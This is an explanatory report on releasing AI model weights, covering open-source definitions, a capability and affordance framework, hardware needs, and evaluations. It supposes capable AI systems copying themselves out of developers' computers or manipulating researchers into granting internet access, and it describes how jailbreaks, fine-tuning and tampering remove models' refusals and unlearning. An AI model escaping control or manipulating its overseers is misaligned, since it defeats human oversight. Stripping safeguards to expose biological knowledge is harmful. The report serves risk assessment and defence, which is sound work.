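# Releasing AI Model Weights: What a Released Model Could Do and How the Law Treats It

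## What is released, and what an affordance is

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone may download. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, connect it to other software, train it further and pass it on. A developer who keeps the weights private and sells access through a website or a programming interface controls all of this and can cut a user off. Meta was among the first large companies to release a language model, publishing LLaMA on 24 February 2023 (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). By the end of 2026, developers in China and the United States had published models with more than a trillion weights. According to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*, businesses like the control and the often lower cost, while security experts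 fear that some of these models will be used for cyberattacks.

### What a developer can publish

A language model is a neural network, which is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next piece of a reply. The architecture is the plan of those operations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. In training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with a very large body of text or other data and adjusts the weights to improve the output. The result is a set of files of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that Amazon's model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (in practice, weights) and uses 55 billion of them for each token, a word or fragment of a word, that it processes.

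Running a trained model is called inference, and inference code is the software that loads the weights, feeds an input through the architecture and returns the output. Meta published its own inference code with LLaMA. Today most people who run open-weight models use general-purpose programs, and the most popular are SGLang and vLLM, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). A model that people are allowed to download may still be inconvenient to run. The same report cautioned that Ergo might not be easy to run outside Amazon at first, because Amazon had optimised it for its own chips.

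Developers use training data and training code to produce the weights. The data are the texts, images or other examples from which the model learned. The code includes the programs that cleaned and filtered those examples, the training program and the settings with which the developer ran it. Most developers who publish weights keep all of this secret. This mainly hinders people who want to check how the model was made or to rebuild it, since using or modifying the model requires much less.

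People who have a model's weights can change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. They need suitable data and enough computing power, but not the original training set. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, describes what outsiders can do with weights alone as largely "superficial fine-tuning". That is a fair complaint about the limits on scientific collaboration, but it understates the risk. Sharkey and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, whose framework supplies most of the vocabulary below, cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a language model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of the computation used in its original training.

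Scaffolding is code that people write around a model. It gives the model tasks and tools, and passes its output to further steps or to other copies of the model. In Tree of Thought, for instance, one language model proposes several next steps towards solving a problem, a second rates them, and the program continues only from the most promising. Other scaffolds run a model in a loop so it can work through a long task as an agent, with little human intervention.

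An AI system consists of a model plus the settings that shape its behaviour, chiefly the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each user's request) and any database from which the model retrieves text. A model with no particular skill at hacking may gain some, without any change to its weights, if its system prompt contains the manual for a hacking tool.

### Open-weight and open source

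Many developers call a model "open source" as soon as its weights are public. The Open Source Initiative uses the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which it published in October 2024, grants everyone four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without modifications. Freedoms are worth little without the materials to exercise them, so the developer must also supply what the definition calls the "preferred form to make modifications". For ordinary software that is the source code. For a machine-learning system it has these parts:

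- **Parameters:** the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that the Initiative approves.
- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved licence.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

An open-weight release, by contrast, may include only the weights. The Initiative applies the same requirements to a whole system, a model or the weights alone, so even what it calls "open source weights" must come with the code and the data information.

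The definition requires a complete description of all the training data and a list of where to obtain any that is publicly available or on sale. Young overstates this requirement by describing the training data as a key element of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data by legal status. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on, and say exactly where to find data that others can inspect online or buy. They must describe in detail any data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, so that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

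This last allowance drew the sharpest criticism. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), on his site Schneier on Security, that training data are the source code of a neural network because they program it, and that a definition which lets developers keep some of them secret "makes no sense". The Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not usually start from its data, and that many laws permit training on material but forbid passing it on. It argues that requiring every dataset would limit open source AI to the few fields where all the data are free. Both sides have a point, because they have different freedoms in mind. Schneier's objection is strong for the freedom to study a model, since missing data can hide the origin of a bias or a fault, but weaker for the freedom to modify it,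 since people have fine-tuned many models whose training data are secret.

Few prominent models meet even the Initiative's version. When volunteers tested the definition in 2024, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms, or both. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. Complete releases exist outside that group. Mozilla's chief technology officer points to a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

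Licences also separate the terms. Amazon lets people download Ergo, modify it and build it into commercial products for free, provided they follow an acceptable use policy. That condition is hard to reconcile with a freedom to use the system for any purpose. In this report, an open-weight model is any model whose weights the public may download, whatever its licence and whether or not its data and training code are public, so Ergo is still an open-weight model.

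For someone deciding on a release, the choice between private and public weights matters more than the choice between open-weight and open source. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, equip it with tools and alter it. Publishing the training data and code as well helps others understand and reproduce it.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Publishing a model's weights does not change them, but it can greatly change what the model does in the world. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, November 2023) provides terms for this difference. It traces the causes of an AI system's effects backwards from the harm to the developer's decisions. One link in that chain is the system's **affordances**, the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. Examples include internet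 access, a tool for running code, a robot arm and a large number of users.

What a system can do depends on its affordances as well as its training, so Sharkey and colleagues use the word "capabilities" in several senses.

A system's **absolute capabilities** are all the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can currently obtain those affordances. For example, a trained system in cold storage cannot hold a conversation, because nobody has loaded it onto a computer, but conversation is still among its absolute capabilities.

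**Contextual capabilities** are the behaviours a system could exhibit right now with the affordances it has. Browsing the web is not a contextual capability of a system without an internet connection, even if the system has learned everything it needs to browse.

**Reachable capabilities** are a system's contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it can obtain for itself from its present situation. For example, a system such as OpenAI's GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers on its own, but if it could browse the web, it could find a calculator page and get the right sum there. Six-digit addition would then be a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

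Let C, R and A be the sets of contextual, reachable and absolute capabilities of one system. Then C ⊆ R ⊆ A, meaning that everything the system can do now is also within its reach, and everything within its reach is something it could do under some conditions.

Capability differs from **propensity**, a system's tendency to behave in one way rather than another. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, usually refused requests for harmful content politely. It could still produce that content, as users showed by "jailbreaking" it, or finding wordings that got around the refusals. Refusals are therefore evidence about a system's propensities, but they don't show that it lacks a capability.

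The central claim Sharkey and colleagues draw from these definitions is that when a system gains affordances, its absolute capabilities stay constant while its contextual and reachable capabilities grow. Absolute capabilities and affordances are thus separate dimensions, and the need for auditing rises with either. By auditing, they mean external or internal checks that include tests for dangerous abilities. A modest model with millions of users and many tools may need as much scrutiny as a stronger one with tightly restricted access. They therefore argue that a developer's plan to widen a system's affordances should itself be audited.

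The claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Its first half is true by definition, because absolute capabilities already include everything a system could do with every possible affordance, so no new affordance can add to them. The half about auditing also requires that more contextual and reachable capabilities mean more potential for harm. That is plausible as a general rule but does not hold for every affordance. Access to a calculator, for example, lets a language model do more but hardly makes it more dangerous. Neither dimension has a unit of measurement, so an auditor can use the framework to determine that a change matters, but not how much.

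A system's absolute capabilities are constant only while its weights, prompts and databases stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues say that a new system prompt or retrieval database can change them, and that fine-tuning can change them considerably. A person who downloads a model can do all of these things. Publishing the weights does not itself change the model's absolute capabilities, but it lets other people build new systems from the model, and those may have absolute capabilities that the original lacked.

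The other concerns the independence of the two dimensions, which weakens as systems become more capable. Thieves have more reason to steal the weights of a very capable model, and such a model might be able to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a dangerous system whose contextual capabilities are small because its only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it were capable enough, its reachable capabilities would still be large, because it might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access.

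A model in storage has only absolute capabilities. When its developer offers it as a chat service without web access, its contextual capabilities are those of a chatbot, and its reachable capabilities depend largely on what the service and its users allow. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can load the model and give it whatever tools they own, which moves its reachable capabilities closer to its absolute ones. The two may still differ, because absolute capabilities cover "any hypothetical set of affordances", including equipment that nobody has or can afford.

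### Affordances of a system and actions open to people

Research on openness uses a similar term, "afforded actions", in a different sense. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) extracted 98 concepts, such as open access and open surgery, from about 224,000 article abstracts and compared their definitions to find out what "open" means across the sciences. Some definitions rest on properties of the open thing, some on hoped-for effects such as transparency, and others on afforded actions, meaning what openness enables somebody to do. The Open Source Initiative's freedoms to use, study, modify and share are afforded actions in this sense.

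Below, "affordance" on its own means what the world offers to an AI system, as Sharkey and colleagues use the word. "Afforded action" means what a release offers to people, which is the sense Paris and colleagues give to "affordance".

A licence that permits an action is not enough to afford it. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) gives the example of a model whose licence allows modification but whose size makes fine-tuning too expensive for most individuals. Who can modify the model then depends on chip prices and export controls, neither of which the developer controls. In another, hypothetical example, an organisation publishes a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code and training data, hoping that speakers will adapt it. However generous the terms, few speakers will do so if they do not know that "open source" means they may download and change the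 model.

The actions open to people and the affordances of systems are connected, since a person who can modify and run a model can also give it tools, but limiting one does not always limit the other. A licence clause that forbids a certain use removes that action for people who obey licences, but it takes no tools away from a copy of the model held by someone who ignores them. High computing costs stop both law-abiding and malicious users, at least until prices fall. An assessment of a release that looks only at the licence will therefore tend to misjudge both its benefits and its risks.

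### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Anews names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai as developers that have expanded their reach by doing so. In Raschka's comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the closed models by his measure. The leading American open-weight model was Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier.

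Other American publishers include the chipmaker Nvidia and two younger companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI. All three appear in a summer survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, summarises the survey. Amazon (2026), in announcing Ergo, also counts Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open among the open-weight models it compares with its own. The table gives one model for each of the main developers.

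| Developer | Country | Open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V3.2 | Anews |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 Coder Next | Anews |
| Z.ai | China | GLM 5.3 | Amazon |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Amazon |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 华尔街见闻 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling | 华尔街见闻 |
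| Arcee AI | United States | Trinity-Large | 华尔街见闻 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | Amazon |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Amazon |

A model that has only been announced has not been released. For example, Mint reported that Nvidia has presented a successor family, Nemotron 4, but does not plan to publish the first of its models until early 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Amazon lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as closed, and Raschka names another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, as the leading proprietary model. On the general index that Mozilla consulted on 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. It is safer to classify models than companies, because one company can have both open and closed models. Google's older T5 passed the Open Source Initiative's test in 2024,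 while Mozilla counts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as closed.

People and firms who modify others' published models far outnumber the well-known developers. Hugging Face held more than three million public models by the end of November, over 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Modification also blurs the line between national industries, since most of the models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations uploaded to the site in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. Most uploads are hardly used. In the summer survey, 1.5% of the model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

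## Listing what a released model could use and what others could change

Anyone assessing a release needs to know what the model could use once it is public and what others could change about it. Sharkey and colleagues name four factors that determine a system's affordances: how widely it is distributed; its actuators, interfaces and scaffolding; whether it trains online or offline; and its guardrails. People who download a model can change all four without asking the developer, so the factors are convenient headings for listing what the model could use and what others could change.

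### From a hosted service to a download

Even when a model is closed, customers who use it through a programming interface (API) can usually write their own system prompts and connect their own tools. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) compared two open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and recorded that users could fine-tune all four.

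In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026), who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, list the powers that the developer of a hosted model keeps. The developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Many open-weight models also run on the servers of hosting companies, which have similar powers over their own customers.

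| Power | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts it | Someone runs a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | Developer | Hosting company | Whoever runs it |
| Limiting requests | Developer | Hosting company | Nobody, though hardware sets a limit |
| Cutting off a user | Developer | Hosting company, on its own service | Nobody |
| Filtering or labelling outputs | Developer | Hosting company | Whoever runs it, if they wish |
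| Replacing a faulty version | Developer | Hosting company | Whoever runs it |

Sharkey and colleagues use "extent of distribution" to mean the number of people a system interacts with and how far it has become part of other systems. The developer of a hosted model can admit users in steps and count them. People who download a model can make as many copies and run as many queries as their hardware allows, and they can share the files. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that a flaw in one popular base model can appear in many products at once. A company that hosts a model can fix it for all its customers, but the makers of those products must each choose to install a corrected version. The inventory should therefore include the products likely to depend on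 the model as well as its likely users. Local copies also have advantages, because they stay available and unchanged, while a provider can alter a hosted model without notice.

Actuators and interfaces connect a model's output to something else, such as a robot arm or a program that runs the code the model writes. API customers may choose which ones to connect, but the provider can still see their requests and close their accounts. A person with the weights can attach any tool or network connection they have, without anyone else having to know. A practical list of what a released model could use would cover internet access, running code, accounts and money, other copies of the model, and physical equipment.

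Toh and Jain's scale of autonomy helps record how a scaffold uses these tools. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single exchange, and a person confirms their use. At level 2, it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify its own deployment. The developer of a hosted product chooses its level, but each person who runs a downloaded model chooses their own, so the inventory should record the highest level at which the model works reliably.

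In 2023 Sharkey and colleagues considered existing systems too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, but they expected slightly more capable ones to do so. Developers now claim much more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announces an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, describes a 48-hour autonomous run in which the model designed and verified a small chip. The company ran this demonstration itself, and the chip's performance figures come from simulation.

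Training can also give a model affordances. In offline training, the developer fixes the data beforehand, and the model's outputs affect almost nothing outside the training program. In online training, the model generates some of the data by acting, for instance by talking to people, so it can affect the world while it is still changing. Even if the developer trained a model entirely offline, a downloader can resume its training online, often with existing software. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a program called Miles could train K3 further on the day Moonshot released its weights. Miles uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning in a sealed test environment is much less risky than letting a model learn from live users, so the inventory should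 name the environment as well as the method.

Guardrails are controls outside the model that limit what it can do, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an advanced agent should need a person's permission to go online, spend money, copy itself or run code. On a hosted service, these controls run on the developer's computers. People who download the weights get the controls only if the developer publishes them too, and can still leave them off. Tse and colleagues observe that an API provider can also label every output as AI-generated with a watermark or tag, but people who run the weights themselves can omit the label. Refusals trained into the weights do come with the download, but they can be removed.

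### Affordances and permissions

A tool's danger can depend on what an AI system is allowed to do with it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a "playbook" on preventing loss of control of AI systems, therefore distinguish affordances, such as an email account, from permissions, which authorise the system to act through its affordances. The account is much safer if the system may read messages and draft replies but not send them.

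Stix and colleagues ask whether the task requires each affordance. If it does, they advise considering every action it could enable and the possible bad consequences, then using permissions to restrict it as far as feasible. They apply the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a system only the permissions it needs for its task. Like Sharkey and colleagues, they also warn of future systems that manipulate people into granting them more permissions.

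Only the person or company running a system can take these steps. A developer who hosts an agent can take them directly, while a developer who publishes weights can only recommend them. Moonshot, for example, warns in its announcement that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets minor problems or ambiguous requests, and advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt or an instruction file. But the model can still use a tool after being instructed not to, so an operator who needs to be sure of a limit has to withhold the tool or the authorisation. An inventory for a release should assume the widest permissions that a careless or hostile operator might grant.

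This does not show that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues leave that risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release worsens it compared with proprietary release. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely particular scenarios are. Their playbook is better used as guidance for operators than as an argument against releasing a model.

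### More to use, or a different system

A browser or a bank account gives an existing system more to use, whereas fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a new retrieval database makes a different system. The inventory should list these separately because they need different tests. An assessor can test what the original system could do with a browser by giving it one, but somebody has to fine-tune the model to find out what a fine-tuned version could do.

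Some modifications take almost no effort. A few worked examples in a prompt can enable a model to do a task that it otherwise fails. A retrieval database can supply facts that the model never learned, so a developer who removed dangerous texts from the training data must still list retrieval as a way to put the information back. Other modifications take more work. Sharkey and colleagues cite Flamingo, whose developers joined a vision model to a language model and trained them to work as one.

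Adding a tool often changes a system's absolute capabilities as well as its affordances. An operator who connects a browser gives the system a new affordance, but usually also adds a prompt explaining how to use it, and that prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues likewise say that a scaffolding program affects the affordances of the models inside it, while the prompts shape their capabilities. A single entry can cover both the tool and the prompt if the test includes both.

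A list of the affordances a released system could use understates what the release makes possible, because people can also change the system itself. Let R(S, E) be everything that system S can reach with affordances E. For a fixed hosted product with system S₀ and affordances E₀, the developer needs to consider R(S₀, E₀). Listing further affordances extends this to R(S₀, E) for every E that users might supply. Since a release also lets people replace S₀, the full set is the union of R(S, E) over every system S that somebody can make from S₀ and every E they can give it. A list of affordances covers only the part where S = S₀.

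Nobody can test every member of that union. Anyone who downloads a model can leave it as it is, so the abilities that testers find in the original are a minimum for what the release offers. Toh and Jain therefore go too far when they conclude that evaluating the published model reveals little about its derivatives. They are right about the maximum, though, because a version that others have fine-tuned, merged with another model or built into an agent may be able to do something dangerous that the original cannot.

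### Weights, code, or both

People who download only the weights of a model with a common design can usually run it in SGLang or vLLM. K3 was harder to run. It combines two forms of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, and LMSYS reports that K3's design broke assumptions in almost every part of the model-serving software. SGLang could still run K3 on the day of its release because SGLang's developers had prepared with Moonshot and Nvidia. Moonshot also contributed code to vLLM. Without Moonshot's help, users would have had to wait, though probably not for long, because the company published a detailed technical report.

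The usefulness of code released without weights depends on its purpose. Inference code needs weights to run. Training code can help people build a similar model if they have suitable data, enough computing power and all the software libraries it requires. Solaiman and colleagues note that code is largely unrunnable when some of those libraries are available only inside one organisation. Agent code, which includes scaffolding, tool connections and environments for agents to work in, can be useful immediately because people can attach it to models they already have.

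When a developer publishes weights and inference code together, anyone with the hardware can run the model. Publishing the training code too makes it easier for others to continue training the model with the developer's methods. This adds little to the model's affordances but widens the range of systems that others can make from it. The inventory should therefore list each component and what the components allow in combination.

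### Agent code as a release of affordances

Publishing agent code can give more affordances to every compatible model already released, but a review that covers only new models will miss it. Moonshot did something close to this when it released K3 in July 2026. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the company published three pieces of infrastructure with the weights: MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, lists six code repositories. One contains a platform of sandboxes, or isolated virtual machines, that Moonshot used to train K3 to act as an agent. AgentEnv appears to be this platform. According to the notes, the repositories carry the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, while the weights have a more restrictive one.

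AgentEnv provides a sandbox for agents to work in, not the loop that feeds them tasks, so it is not scaffolding in the narrow sense. But a sandbox can run commands from any model, so developers can presumably use AgentEnv with older open-weight models too. An assessor should list those models as possible beneficiaries, separately from K3. The same entry should mention that a sandbox can also protect real systems from an agent's mistakes.

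Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives some idea of what tools can add by reporting benchmark scores for the same weights with and without them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them. On ZeroBench, which has hard visual questions, its score rose from 23% to 41% when it could use the programming language Python.

Replacing one scaffold with another made much less difference. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own scaffold, Kimi Code, and 67.3 with another, mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, it scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. Most of these figures come from Moonshot, and two coding benchmarks don't show whether the same is true of other work. But the results suggest that withholding a scaffold adds little safety when people can get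 others that work as well. Publishing the first scaffold for a new kind of task could have a much larger effect.

A model's performance also depends on whether the scaffold suits it. Moonshot trained K3 to rely on a record of its own earlier reasoning, and warns that the model's output may become highly unstable if the scaffold does not pass that record back. An assessor who tests a model with an unsuitable scaffold may therefore underestimate what it can do.

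### Hardware

To run a model at a useful speed, its operator needs enough fast memory to hold the weights. If a model has N weights and each takes b bits, the weights need N × b / 8 bytes. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot published in a 4-bit format:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 TB

An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used type, has 80 GB of memory, so storing the 1,400 GB of weights alone takes at least 18 of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the published files as 1.56 TB, which raises the minimum to 20. Scaling factors and parts stored at higher precision probably account for the extra size. A model with 20 billion weights at 4 bits each needs only about 10 GB, which a good home computer can provide.

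A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the total memory needed is about 20% more than the weights alone take up. The table uses this estimate for K3, the 20-billion-weight example and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in their comparison.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size of weights | 80 GB accelerators, weights only | With 20% more memory |
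|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion weights | 4 | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 405 GB | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 11 | 13 |
| Kimi K3, calculated | 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 | 21 |
| Kimi K3, published files | Mostly 4 | 1.56 TB | 20 | 24 |

These are rough minimums. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 at 16 bits would need 12 H100s to handle its longest permitted input, and put their cost at $300,000 in early 2025. At the same price per accelerator, 24 accelerators for K3 would cost $600,000, excluding servers and electricity. Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked accelerators to run K3 efficiently.

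K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but this mainly saves computation. The model contains 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, and selects 16 of them for each token. Because the selection changes from token to token, the operator still needs all the experts in memory.

Modifying a model can require much more hardware than running it. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 TB of memory, about four times the size of its 16-bit weights. At the same ratio, K3 would need more than 22 TB, or about 280 accelerators with 80 GB each, though the actual figure may differ because the two models have different architectures. Methods such as LoRA need less memory because they train only a small number of added weights, but the resulting model sometimes performs worse than a fully fine-tuned one.

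Hardware limits can also weaken quickly. Newer accelerators have more memory, and people can rent them by the hour. They can also pay a hosting company to run the model, although the company can then monitor them and close their accounts. Other developers may compress a model so that it fits on less hardware. Faizee reports in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a personal blog post, that Unsloth published compressed versions of K3 on 29 July, two days after Moonshot released the weights. These versions still needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Compression alters the weights and can reduce performance, so the inventory should list a compressed version as a separate system.

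### Skill, usability and four kinds of actor

Solaiman and colleagues divide access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing includes hardware and its costs. Technical usability covers the software and skills people need to operate a model. Utility includes the languages a model handles, the types of input it accepts and how much text it can process at once. K3, for instance, accepts images and can process about a million tokens at once, so an assessor should consider tasks that involve photographs or very long documents.

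Making a model easier to use or more useful helps both legitimate and malicious users. A simple chat interface lets people without technical training use a model, including people who want to produce harmful material. A model that writes well in more languages is useful to more people around the world, but also to attackers in regions with few resources for detecting misuse.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor who might use or misuse an open-weight model:

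- **Ordinary users** do not modify the weights. They run models with existing software and may use published jailbreaks or other ready-made ways around safeguards.
- **Skilled developers** have the computing power of a single server and use public tools for LoRA, other fine-tuning and model editing.
- **Professional teams** have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning, for building agents and for optimising a whole system.
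- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

An assessor can use the hardware figures to judge which of these groups could run or modify a model. Many ordinary users could run a model with 20 billion weights at home, and a skilled developer could modify it on one server. K3's published weights need more than twice the 640 GB of accelerator memory in a typical server with eight 80 GB accelerators. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from malicious use of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from actors with substantial resources.

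Tse and colleagues consider the groups' effects on one another more important than what any group can do alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download and run without knowing how the team did it. An assessor should therefore keep a dangerous modification in the inventory even if very few people could make it.

Republishing a model does not remove the hardware barrier in the same way, because an altered K3 has as many weights as the original. Each user still needs enough memory or a company willing to host it. Compression reduces the memory needed, and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce it much further. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 that has 8 billion weights and runs on a personal computer. A distilled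 model may lack some of the original's abilities, so it needs its own entry and tests. For a very large model, the assessor has to estimate both how soon somebody will publish a dangerous modification and how soon the people likely to misuse it will be able to run it.

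## Testing the most a released model could do

Most developers test a model in the form they plan to publish. Since people who download the model can retrain it or give it tools, that version's score is only a lower bound on what the release makes possible.

The bound can be very low. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. The testers gave the model long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. With its safety training intact, it scored zero because it refused to answer. After the testers trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, the copy scored above their human-expert baseline of about 20%. A **worst-case evaluation** measures a model after testers have equipped and retrained it as a capable adversary might.

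Let s(S, E) be the score of system S with affordances E on a test of some dangerous ability. An assessor would like to know

W = max s(S, E)

over all the systems and affordances that the release makes possible. Testers can try only some of these combinations, so apart from measurement error their highest score is at most W. Trying stronger combinations brings the result closer to W but never turns it into an upper bound. Tse and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds". A successful attack proves that somebody can bring the ability out, while a failed one proves only that these testers did not.

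### What tampering reveals that prompts miss

Many testers look for dangerous abilities by writing prompts that might get around a model's safeguards. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much this misses. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They saved eight versions for each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

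Che and colleagues then attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six altered the model's weights or the intermediate values it computes. They measured the models' remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

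| Model | Score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Across the eight methods, the best input attack raised the score by an average of 4.5 percentage points, and the best tampering attack raised it by about 34. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge. Tamper attack resistance was the most robust method, but the model it produced often had trouble writing fluent text. Tampering barely raised the original model's score, so the attacks probably recovered knowledge that unlearning had hidden rather than teaching the models much that was new.

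Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also supplied a private input attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests for closed models too, as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. Input attacks did better than fine-tuning on a few models, which is a reason to run both kinds of test.

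Tampering also took less computation than the leading input attacks, and no fine-tuning run needed more than 16 training steps. Che and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models that other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. But all these models descend from one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of model size in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Working at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, they published software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They applied it to models from Meta's Llama-3 family with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

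For biology, they used WMDP-Bio to measure what each model knew, and 283 openly dangerous questions to measure how often it complied. They multiplied the two results to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities":

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this quantity between the model without safeguards and the model as published.

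Accuracy in the Llama-3 family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The published models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. For the largest model, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give about 0.04 at 5% compliance (0.85 × 0.05) and about 0.81 at 95% (0.85 × 0.95). The smallest model would reach only about 0.52 at 95% compliance (0.55 × 0.95).

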